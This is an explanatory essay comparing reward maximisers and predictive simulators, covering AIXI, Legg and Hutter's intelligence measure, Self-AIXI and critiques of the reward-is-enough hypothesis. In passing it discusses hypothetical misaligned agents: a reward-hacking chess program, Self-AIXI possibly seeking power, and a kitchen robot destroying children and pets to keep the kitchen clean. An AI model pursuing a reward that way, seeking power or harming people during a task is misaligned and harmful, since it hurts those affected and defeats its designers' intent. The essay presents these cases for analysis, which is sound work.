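# Reward maximisers and simulators: is reward necessary for intelligence?

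## Reward, prediction and three meanings of "necessary"

Machine learning has two main ways of making a system capable. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that its later rewards are larger. In predictive learning, the system is given part of some data, assigns probabilities to what comes next, and changes so that it would have assigned a higher probability to what actually came next. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, was trained by reinforcement learning. Large language models are first trained by predictive learning on text.

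Each method comes with a view of what intelligence is. The computer scientist John McCarthy called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, start from that definition and express the goals as rewards. One of them, Richard Sutton, now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to the notes to an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Other researchers define intelligence mainly in terms of prediction. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including reward optimisation and predictive ability. Chen finds that the predictive definition has a lot of explanatory power but cannot explain how a prediction leads to behaviour that benefits the predictor, and so adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

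### Agents, rewards and predictors

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes the standard picture of reinforcement learning as a loop. An agent receives a description of the current state of its environment, which is everything outside the agent, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the loop repeats. The agent picks actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

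One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (on a low battery) go home to recharge. Each can is worth +1, and a flat battery costs 3, because somebody has to come and rescue the robot. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy. What the training tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

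$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a can collected on the next step adds 1 to the return, and a can collected ten steps after that adds about 0.35. With γ = 0, the robot would never go home to recharge, because recharging gives no immediate reward, while waiting sometimes brings in a can.

Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent even when the hardware that computes it is inside a robot's body. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

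A goal, which is a looser notion than a reward, is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour reliably brings about. A system can have a goal without any reward. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees although nobody trained it. Levine (2026) describes a test in *Math for AI Safety* that shows how much this definition depends on the word "reliably". If the thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make the room colder when the room gets cold.

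Reward maximisers and reward-seekers differ in a similar way. A reward maximiser is a system whose behaviour was selected, by training or planning, for high return. A reward-seeker is a trained system that itself aims at getting reward. As Levine notes, reinforcement learning often doesn't produce reward-seekers, especially when the system is used in conditions unlike those of its training.

A predictor instead gives probabilities for data, and its score depends only on how accurate they were, never on what its outputs cause. The usual score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 nats if that probability was 0.9 and about 4.6 nats if it was 0.01. Language models predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product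 of the probabilities of its tokens (*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, 2024), so the loss on the text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. A model trained only to reduce this loss is called a base model.

A simulator is a predictor run repeatedly on its own output. The program samples the next token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again. This produces a continuation that is plausible given the training data. If the data contain people arguing, planning and trying to get things, the continuation can too. These simulated characters can pursue goals even though training never scored the model on reaching a goal. The account of GPT models as simulators builds on this idea.

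### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Take a bent coin that lands heads on 70% of tosses, each toss independent of the rest. A predictor that always gives heads the probability q has an expected log loss of

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the best q is 0.7, where the expected loss is about 0.61 nats. The expected loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. At q = 1, the loss is infinite as soon as a tail turns up. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if its expected value is best only at the true probability. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) describes the incentive this creates, which is that a forecaster does best by announcing the probability they really believe.

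The remaining 0.61 comes from randomness in the source, which no predictor can remove. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) gives the general identity that expected log loss equals the entropy of the source, which measures this randomness, plus an error term that measures how far the prediction is from the truth. Training can reduce only the error term, which is 0.15 at q = 0.9, while the entropy is still 0.61.

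Now suppose a system gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and nothing for a wrong guess. If it guesses heads with probability h, it is right with probability 0.7h + 0.3(1 − h), or 0.3 + 0.4h. This increases with h, so the best policy is h = 1. A reward maximiser therefore guesses heads every time and is right on 70% of tosses.

A simulator samples from its prediction, so it outputs heads on 70% of tosses and tails on 30%, independently of how the coin lands. It is right when both are heads (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are tails (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which happens 58% of the time. It therefore earns less than the maximiser, which always outputs heads. However, it imitates the coin perfectly, and the maximiser's output is a very poor imitation because this coin will practically never produce a thousand heads in a row.

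Psychologists call the 58% strategy probability matching and have long treated it as a standard example of human irrationality. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave adult humans and Guinea baboons the same kind of task, in which one shape was rewarded on 70% of trials. Humans tended to match when there were only two shapes to choose from. Baboons, working for food pellets with no second try after a mistake, maximised. One explanation is that the humans were looking for a pattern in the sequence. This fits earlier experiments, in which people who matched when there was no pattern did better than others when there was one. Matching may therefore come from a habit that helps people in other tasks.

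The three systems have the same information about the coin but behave differently because each has a different task. The predictor also outputs only a probability, which must still be turned into a choice. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* treats this step as a separate decision policy, usually either picking the most likely option or matching, which means choosing each option with its predicted probability.

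Keeping that step separate helps when the payment changes. Suppose a correct "tails" earns 3 and a correct "heads" still earns 1. Saying heads then earns an average of 0.7 a toss and saying tails earns 0.9, so the best policy is now to say tails. Someone who predicts heads with probability 0.7 can work this out at once. Someone who has only the trained habit of saying heads knows that heads is more likely but not by how much, which isn't enough to choose.

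The coin example leaves out the effects of actions, which is a large omission. The guesses don't affect the coin, but the robot's choice to search drains its battery. In the full loop, a prediction is useful for acting only if it covers what would follow from each possible action. An internal model that predicts this is called a world model.

The word "reward" can also mislead. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) derives the same result about log scores and calls the predictor's score a "reward", in quotation marks. If every training score counts as reward, then every trained system is a reward maximiser. The question has content only if reward means a number that depends on the effects of the system's actions.

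### Three claims about necessity

"Reward is necessary for intelligence" can mean at least three things, and people often use arguments for one as if they supported another.

The descriptive claim is that any intelligent behaviour can be written as the maximisation of some reward. This is trivially true. For any policy, we can define a reward that is 1 whenever the system does something the policy might do in that state, and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets 1 on every step, which is the most any policy can get, so it is optimal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves the result this way, with rewards of 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The construction works equally well for a grandmaster and for a program that prints the letter "a" forever, so the mere fact that a behaviour maximises some reward can't be evidence of intelligence.

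This reward can even fail to capture what was interesting about the behaviour. The coin simulator sometimes says heads and sometimes tails, so the reward is given for both answers. A system that always says heads earns just as much, so the reward does not capture the 70% probability. In the same proof, the policy is the only optimal one if it is deterministic, which the simulator is not.

Behaviour also does not show which reward a system is maximising. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that for any reward and any policy, some planner (a procedure that turns rewards into behaviour) produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. To say something informative about a system, one has to name a reward in advance, preferably a short one, and show that it predicts what the system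 does in new situations. Silver and colleagues grant that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. They intend their reward-is-enough hypothesis as a much stronger claim, that one simple reward in a rich world would produce the many abilities that make up intelligence.

(The cheap construction covers single policies only. A task that ranks many policies against each other is harder to capture, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that for some such tasks no reward of the standard kind exists.)

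The definitional claim is that intelligence cannot be defined without reward. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* comes close to this claim. It argues that intelligence involves an agent, an environment and a goal, and that building the goal into the agent would restrict it to that one goal. The goal therefore has to come from outside the agent, and the paper argues that a reward signal is the most flexible and elegant way to send it. But using reward to express the goal is a choice of notation, and a critic can accept the earlier steps and conclude only that intelligence needs goals. McCarthy's definition, for example, includes goals but not rewards.

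A defender of reward can reasonably reply that comparing two agents that both partly succeed requires a scale of success, and that such a scale amounts to a reward. Levine gives a case where the translation into reward is exact. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, a goal is a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to have, and the logarithm of that distribution behaves like a utility. Definitions of this sort that claim not to need reward may differ from reward definitions less than they appear to. Defining intelligence as accurate prediction avoids the issue, but leaves the gap that Chen found between predicting and benefiting.

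The constructive claim is that nobody can build an intelligent system without using reward in its training. Unlike the other two, it is a claim about engineering, and only built systems can settle it. Silver and colleagues argue for part of it. They write that prediction offers no principle for selecting actions, so it cannot be enough on its own for goal-directed intelligence. In the coin example, the prediction of 0.7 does not by itself determine which guess to make. But the missing piece may be small, since adding the single rule "say whatever has the highest expected payment" turns the prediction into the best policy. Applying that rule requires knowing the payments, but not training on them. It is much harder to say whether such a rule still works when actions have long chains of consequences.

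The claim that reward is necessary must also be limited to the training of the system itself, or it can't be tested. Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and on that reading evolution trained every animal by reward. One could argue, perhaps correctly, that reward therefore contributed indirectly to language models too, because creatures shaped by reward wrote their training text.

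Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A base model's behaviour maximises some reward, as all behaviour does, but the model was trained without any. And even if every capable system turned out to need reward in training, it wouldn't follow that a definition of intelligence has to mention reward.

### What "having a chance" could mean

The leading systems of 2026 combine both methods, with developers training a base model on prediction and then training it further with reward from human preferences and from mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers. The debate over prediction and reward is therefore largely about what each contributes. The question of whether a predictor "has a chance" against a reward maximiser, or the other way round, can still mean four different things, and a system can win in one sense and lose in another.

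Learning from reward can take a lot of experience because the reward may carry little information. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the end of a game and then +1 or −1, so a whole game of Go yielded at most one bit of reward. A predictor gets a graded score on every token of its text. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience a reward-trained agent will need, but they point out that the agent can also learn from everything else it observes, including by predicting those observations.

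In another sense, reward is necessary if a system can't reach the highest levels of skill without it. Predictors that learn from recorded behaviour may be limited by what was recorded. Silver and colleagues argue that even a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Trial and error can find moves that nobody has recorded. They accept that predictors can generalise somewhat beyond their data, but how far is an empirical question.

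The range of tasks a system can do is a separate question from its peak skill. DeepMind applied one method to Go, chess and shogi, but trained it separately for each game, with a different reward. A text predictor covers whatever people have written about, and, as the coin example showed, a prediction can serve several payoffs while a trained habit serves only one. However, Silver and colleagues doubt that learning from human data could ever be enough for non-human goals and environments.

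The last is safety in use. A reward can differ from what its designers wanted. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Log loss gives a predictor no incentive to bring anything about, but its outputs can still be harmful, because a simulator will play a dangerous character as readily as a kind one if the text so far makes that character likely.

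## AIXI: the formal theory that defines intelligence by reward

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, in 2000. No computer could run it exactly, since it has to consider infinitely many programs. But its definition is short and precise, so we can check where it uses reward and whether anything else could replace reward.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

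Hutter and Shane Legg wrote *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* to put a number on the intelligence of any machine. They collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum runs over E, the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. V is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1 and they don't need to choose a discount factor. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

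The weights are a version of Occam's razor. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour agents that assume the simpler rule.

One could tell the agent its goal in words, but that wouldn't work for a dog or a cat, and a reward signal needs no language. Legg and Hutter have the environment supply the reward, mostly for convenience. They concede that a universe has no built-in reward for particular agents, and that the most accurate framework would include a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the environment.

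To see the formula at work, suppose that only two environments exist. Each lasts ten rounds. In every round the agent presses left or right, and a correct press earns 0.1. In environment A, left is always correct. In environment B, left is correct in odd rounds and right in even rounds. Let A take 2 bits to describe and B take 4, which makes their weights 1/4 and 1/16. (Real programs would be longer.)

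A stubborn policy always presses left. A curious policy presses left, then right. If pressing right gave a reward, it keeps alternating. Otherwise, it presses left from then on.

| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Υ if B takes 4 bits | Υ if B takes 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.266 |
| Curious | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.288 | 0.256 |

The curious policy scores slightly higher, but it would score lower if B's program were one bit longer. This sensitivity is a weakness of the measure because program length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, but expect that switching between simple languages would matter little for highly intelligent machines. Another weakness is that no program can compute K for every environment.

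The measure gives sensible results in clear cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which actions led to reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher than random behaviour because it earns slightly more reward in almost every environment.

### Prediction without reward

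One half of AIXI is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It starts with every program that could be producing the observations, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length. After each observation, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that observation. The method's prediction, usually written ξ, is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

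In the two-environment example, suppose the agent presses left in round 1 and gets paid. Both environments predicted this, so the weights remain in the ratio 4 to 1, and ξ gives an 80% probability that left will pay in round 2. The predictor treats the payment like any other observation, and its method would be the same if the payment were a loss or a coloured light.

We can derive how good these predictions are in two lines. Since the average ξ includes the true program μ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, it gives any sequence x at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it:

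$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)} \mu(x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu)$$

The left side is the predictor's total log loss. This loss is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true program from the start, however long the sequence is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states the general form of the bound, in which the total error is at most proportional to the logarithm of 1 over the true program's initial weight.

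Suppose the program for the coin that lands heads 70% of the time is 4 bits long. Because the tosses are random, every predictor has an average loss of at least about 0.61 nats per toss, or 610 nats over a thousand tosses. Solomonoff's predictor, which doesn't know the coin's bias in advance, loses at most another 2.8 nats in total.

So an ideal learner can learn to predict any computable source without receiving a reward. The source doesn't have to repeat itself or stay the same over time. I think this is the strongest theoretical point in favour of prediction, but K(μ) may be enormous for the real world, and no program can compute ξ exactly. A program can approximate ξ from below with ever better estimates, but Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI can't be approximated this way. Practical versions have to use a smaller set of programs. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) does this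 by replacing ξ with a mixture that a computer can handle.

A more important limit for agents is that the bound covers only the observations the predictor receives. An agent that never presses right never observes an error in its predictions about pressing right, so those predictions can stay wrong forever. *AIXIjs* (2017) contrasts such agents with passive learners, which can overcome any bias in their starting weights if they get enough data.

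### Planning with reward

The other half of AIXI turns predictions into actions. *The New AI* describes AIXI as Solomonoff's scheme combined with an expectimax computation, which averages over what the environment might do and maximises over what the agent might do. The value of taking action a after history h is

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{o,r} \xi(o,r \mid h,a)\,\Big[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(h',a')\Big]$$

where o is the next observation, r is the next reward, and h′ is the history with a, o and r added. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. This is the first point at which reward is treated differently from other observations.

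In round 2 of the example, pressing left has an expected reward of 0.08 and pressing right one of 0.02. Either press reveals which environment the agent is in, so both lead to full reward in the remaining eight rounds. AIXI therefore presses left. It earns 1.0 in A and 0.9 in B, so its Υ is 0.306, the highest any policy can get here.

AIXI also has the highest possible Υ in general, because Υ is the expected reward when ξ supplies the observations, and AIXI is the policy that maximises that expected reward. The theorem follows from these definitions, so it can't show that Υ captures intelligence.

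AIXI also may not learn to do well in every environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is sure to end up within 0.25 of the best possible value (on a scale from 0 to 1) in every environment. An agent that stops exploring may never discover actions that would earn it more reward.

The planning half also depends on choices that prediction can't settle. Some of Solomonoff's programs stop producing output, so his probabilities can add up to less than 1. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), earlier work treated the missing probability as a chance of death, after which the reward is zero forever. An agent whose rewards are all negative then seeks death, because zero is the best reward it can get.

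### Agents that seek knowledge instead

Laurent Orseau generalised AIXI by replacing the reward r with a utility function, which is any rule that assigns a number to the history so far. If the rule returns the reward contained in the latest observation, the result is AIXI. The rule could instead count how many cans the agent has seen a robot collect. *AIXIjs* calls such agents fully autonomous because they don't depend on an outside reward signal to learn.

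Orseau's best-known examples are two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent values observations to which its predictor assigned low probability, while an information-seeking agent values observations that change its beliefs about which environment it is in. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines this information gain as the relative entropy between the agent's beliefs after and before an observation.

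For example, an entropy-seeking agent could watch the bent coin forever, collecting an average of 0.61 nats of surprise per toss. An information-seeking agent loses interest once it knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, because further tosses teach it nothing.

Knowledge-seekers don't have AIXI's exploration problem. They only explore, so, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, they never have to trade exploration off against earning reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of knowledge-seeker eventually act optimally, by their own standard of value, in every deterministic computable environment. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it didn't take.

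However, a knowledge-seeker can do badly on Υ. In round 2 of the example, either press reveals which environment the agent is in, which is worth 0.72 bits. After that, an information-seeking agent has nothing left to learn, so it has no reason to prefer one press over the other. If it breaks ties at random, it is right half the time and gets an Υ of 0.156, the same as an agent that knows nothing and presses at random.

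These agents have a utility function over histories instead of an external reward signal, but they still maximise a number that depends on the effects of their actions. I'd call that renaming reward, or at least moving it. The goal is now inside the agent, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

Information gain goes further, since nobody has to specify what the agent should want. *AIXIjs* describes knowledge as an objective quantity, except that it depends on the choice of possible environments and their starting weights. But the agent still plans as AIXI does, using information gain instead of reward to rank the outcomes it might bring about. Of everything described so far, only Solomonoff's predictor works without a quantity that ranks outcomes.

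### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI's planning is extremely wasteful because it has to search through every possible future again after each observation. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent called Self-AIXI that replaces most of this search with prediction. Besides its mixture of environments ξ, it has a mixture of policies ζ, which it updates on its own past actions. It chooses

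$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

where Q is the return that the agent expects if it takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. The chosen action is at least as good as what ζ predicted. ζ then learns to predict these small improvements, the next choices improve on those, and so on. DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero do something similar when they train a network to predict the moves that their search selects.

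In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others. Catt and colleagues also prove that the expected gap in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero over time, assuming that the true environment is in ξ, that Self-AIXI's own policy is in ζ, and that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This last assumption means roughly that the agent's shortfall from the optimum would not be much larger after an action it avoids than after the one it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this assumption holds outside exotic cases but don't prove it.

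A game with two button presses shows why this last assumption matters. The reward is 1 for pressing right twice, 0.1 for pressing left first, and 0 for pressing right and then left. After pressing right once, Self-AIXI would certainly press right again. But if ζ assigns that second press a probability of only 5%, the agent expects a reward of 0.05 from starting with right, so it starts with left. It may then do the same in every game and never collect the observations that would correct ζ.

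Kim and Lee call the assumptions behind the original proof unjustified and repair the proof by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. In the game above, the agent would eventually press right by chance and see what it does next. This lets them prove that the agent ends up close to the optimum, with a gap that depends on how often it acts at random.

Their proof still requires the agent's own policy to be in ζ, which is hard to meet because the policy is itself defined using ζ. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) places Self-AIXI in a setting with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Meulemans and colleagues show that this setting solves the problem.

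Kim and Lee also describe an agent, AIQI, that has no world model. It predicts its future reward directly from the history and the action it is considering, and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random actions. AIQI can also get arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run, under a similar assumption that its class of predictors includes the true one. So an agent can come close to AIXI without a long search, and even without a model of its environment. But AIQI and Self-AIXI both still use reward to compare actions.

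### Does Self-AIXI seek power?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that agents like Self-AIXI maximise empowerment as well as reward. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has. It is defined as the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next few actions and the situation that follows. For example, a robot that can reliably reach any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and a robot locked in one room has none.

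They rewrite an approximate version of empowerment as a sum of two terms:

$$\text{variational empowerment} = -\,(\text{gap between } \zeta \text{ and the optimal policy}) + \text{empowerment}$$

The gap is a relative entropy, so it is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches the optimal policy and the gap shrinks towards zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises empowerment. They also conclude that it could therefore seek power out of something like curiosity, even when power brings no extra reward.

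I don't think the equation supports this. When the gap closes, the approximation equals the true empowerment, but the true empowerment can still be small. If a robot gets all its reward by staying in a locked room, it can follow the optimal policy and have no empowerment.

The argument also relies on the convergence proof by Catt and colleagues, which makes an unproven assumption, and on penalising the gap, which the original Self-AIXI doesn't do. The paper contains no experiments. Reward also remains in the Q-values, so even if the argument worked, it would give the agent a second drive without removing reward.

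### Agents inside the world they predict

AIXI and Self-AIXI model the agent as separate from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues instead use a single mixture over "universes", each of which produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent then treats its own choices as evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents that resemble it.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each player might get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting earns it 0.4 more if the copy cooperates and 0.2 more if the copy defects. An embedded agent predicts that the copy will do whatever it does itself, so it compares 0.6 with 0.2 and cooperates. The two agents face the same rewards and behave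 differently only because they predict the copy's choice differently.

These results require the mixture to include the true universe, with the agent in it, and to give every possible history some probability. The first requirement is harder to meet. Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that meets it even when other agents in that universe use the same predictor. The agents' predictions then converge to the truth, and each agent's behaviour becomes nearly the best response to its own beliefs, where the best response is still the one with the highest discounted sum of rewards.

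If we deleted that sum, the mixture could still predict both actions and observations. Sampling from it would give us a simulator, which would play out whatever the agents in it tend to do without favouring continuations with high reward. Meulemans and colleagues point out that today's foundation models also predict actions and observations together, and they present their agents as an idealised model of AI agents built on foundation models.

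### What a definition of intelligence needs

A measure of how well agents achieve goals has to rank outcomes. Without a ranking, there would be no reason to score AIXI (0.306) above the idle information-seeker (0.156), since both have identified their environment by the end of round 2. The ranking could come from a utility function, or from the separate goal system that Legg and Hutter mention, instead of a reward signal. Υ also doesn't depend on any particular goal, because it includes every computable way of handing out a limited amount of reward.

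A measure of predictive skill doesn't need to rank outcomes. We could keep Legg and Hutter's weights and replace V with how closely a predictor's log loss approaches the lowest possible loss in each environment. Log loss ranks only predictions, so 80% confidence in good news scores the same as 80% confidence in bad news if both come true. Solomonoff's predictor would do extremely well on this measure. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as outperforming all other predictors in a strong sense.

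Legg and Hutter knew of tests along these lines. One asks the subject to continue sequences, as IQ tests do, and another measures how well a program compresses text. They object that these tests involve only sequence prediction and no interaction with an environment. This is a good objection if intelligence has to include acting well, but whether it does is the question at issue.

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, holds that no single number can measure intelligence and treats skill at achieving goals as one of its several aspects. On this view, Υ defines one aspect of intelligence, and it needs something like reward only because that aspect is about getting what one wants.

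## The reward-is-enough hypothesis and what reward can express

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent across every computable environment. Silver and colleagues think one environment and one reward could be enough, if the environment is as complex as the natural world. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that we can understand intelligence and its abilities "as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment".

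A squirrel whose reward is a full stomach has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to bluff so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. A kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they are. It would do better if it could also predict a mess from what people say, or get young children to make less mess.

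Researchers have usually given each ability its own training goal, such as labelling photographs correctly for perception. Silver and colleagues argue that deriving every ability from one reward explains why an animal has each ability. For example, telling crocodiles from logs helps it avoid being eaten. They also argue that abilities derived this way are already integrated. The choice of reward may matter little, because an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually start a company that collects pebbles.

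The hypothesis doesn't cover how to build such an agent. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would in practice become generally intelligent.

Sutton's older reward hypothesis is about goals rather than abilities. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Even if rewards could not express some goals, they could still express the goal of collecting pebbles, and maximising that reward might still produce an intelligent agent. Conversely, agents might fail to learn much from rewards even if rewards could express every goal.

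Neither hypothesis implies that reward is necessary in training. Reward could be enough to produce intelligence without being the only way to do it, just as flying is enough to get from London to Paris but so is taking the train. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) do suggest a way that reward could be necessary. If Sutton's hypothesis is true, a system that could achieve all our goals would be maximising expected reward, "at least implicitly". But this is again a claim about how the system can be described, and it leaves open how the system was trained.

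### Does a rich environment demand every ability?

Silver and colleagues write that any behaviour that maximises reward in a rich environment must show the abilities the environment demands. This holds for a given ability only if every policy without it gets less than the maximum reward.

Suppose a squirrel buries 100 nuts. It recovers 80 if it remembers the places and 70 if it digs wherever it smells a nut. If the extra brain tissue needed for memory burns the energy of 15 nuts over the winter, remembering yields only 65 nuts on balance, and the squirrel does better relying on smell. Silver and colleagues accept that real agents have limited capacity, so trade-offs of this kind should be common.

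Agents also rarely reach the maximum. A robot picking up pebbles on a beach already earns a decent reward, and it would need to found a company only to earn an enormous reward. A trial-and-error learner could get stuck on the beach, because an hour spent founding a company yields fewer pebbles than another hour of picking them up. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee against this. Their practical evidence comes from board games, Atari games and robots that grip objects, which they grant are far narrower than the natural world.

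They also give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Reward within its own lifetime isn't enough, so some of its knowledge must be innate. They credit evolution with supplying that knowledge.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, objects that the whole argument is circular. It defines intelligence as achieving goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then explains intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares this to the doctor in Molière who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The charge is fair against the general statement, but less so against the examples. The claim that collecting the most pebbles requires an understanding of tides, for instance, isn't true by definition and could be disproved.

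Roitblat's other objection is harder to answer. Reward selects among behaviours the system already produces, so something else has to produce them. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar, however useful that would be. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a search algorithm, and an output format that allows only moves in a board game, and Roitblat sees no evidence that it could learn Monopoly. One possible reply is that simple actions can combine into new behaviour, as when AlphaZero found opening sequences that were new to human players. But the designers had already chosen the set of possible moves, and there is no such list for the real world.

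Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that the kitchen robot could follow a cruder policy and destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, pets, children and parents. The kitchen would then stay clean forever, without the robot having to persuade children to be tidier.

Silver and colleagues could answer that in their example people judge cleanliness by occasional inspection, so a robot that kills the inspectors loses its reward. But that gives the robot no reason to spare the hamster. They could also answer that defeating a family that fights back takes plenty of intelligence, and that their hypothesis is about how capable the robot becomes, not how well it behaves. This second answer works, but it gives up the claim that reward would produce the particular abilities they list. Reward would still produce some kind of intelligence, but that would not necessarily include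 the ability to encourage children to make less mess.

The obvious fix is to add penalties for breaking things and hurting anyone. Glukhov replies that an intelligent human then has to write the penalties and check them again whenever the family gets a parakeet or a new baby, and he concludes that the robot's good behaviour depends on intelligence from outside. But a rule against hurting the parakeet contains very little of what the robot needs to know to clean a kitchen. His example is therefore better evidence that a simple reward isn't enough to make a robot safe than that it isn't enough to make one capable.

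### One reward or several

Glukhov adds that real agents nearly always have several conflicting objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) base their whole reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, on this point. They accept reward maximisation but reject the assumption that reward is a scalar (a single number). They propose vector rewards, with one number for each objective.

Silver and colleagues had already written that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". To see what a weighted combination loses, suppose the kitchen robot's owner wants a clean kitchen and a quiet house, and the robot has three ways to spend a day.

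| Policy | Clean | Quiet | Equal-weight average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep clean | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Gentle sweep | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With weight w on cleanliness and 1 − w on quiet, deep cleaning scores 10w and doing nothing scores 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, while the gentle sweep always scores 4. So no choice of weights makes the robot sweep gently, even if that's the only option the owner would tolerate.

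The scalar can be defended in two ways. If the owner cares only about averages, a weighted sum correctly rules out the gentle sweep, because alternating between deep cleaning and doing nothing gives an average of 5 on both counts. If the owner cares about every day, a reward equal to the lower of the day's two scores selects the gentle sweep. This reward is also a single number, but it isn't a weighted sum, and the robot can receive it only once the day's totals are known.

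Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, which they call lexicographic orderings. An owner might want the robot to put safety first and consider cleanliness only when choosing between equally safe policies. Suppose we express this with a reward that subtracts a million points for hurting someone and adds one point for an extra clean plate. The robot will then accept any risk of injury below one in a million to clean that plate. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it. Defenders of scalar reward may say that people accept such risks too, for example whenever they drive to a shop, and that a strict priority followed to the letter would stop the robot from doing anything.

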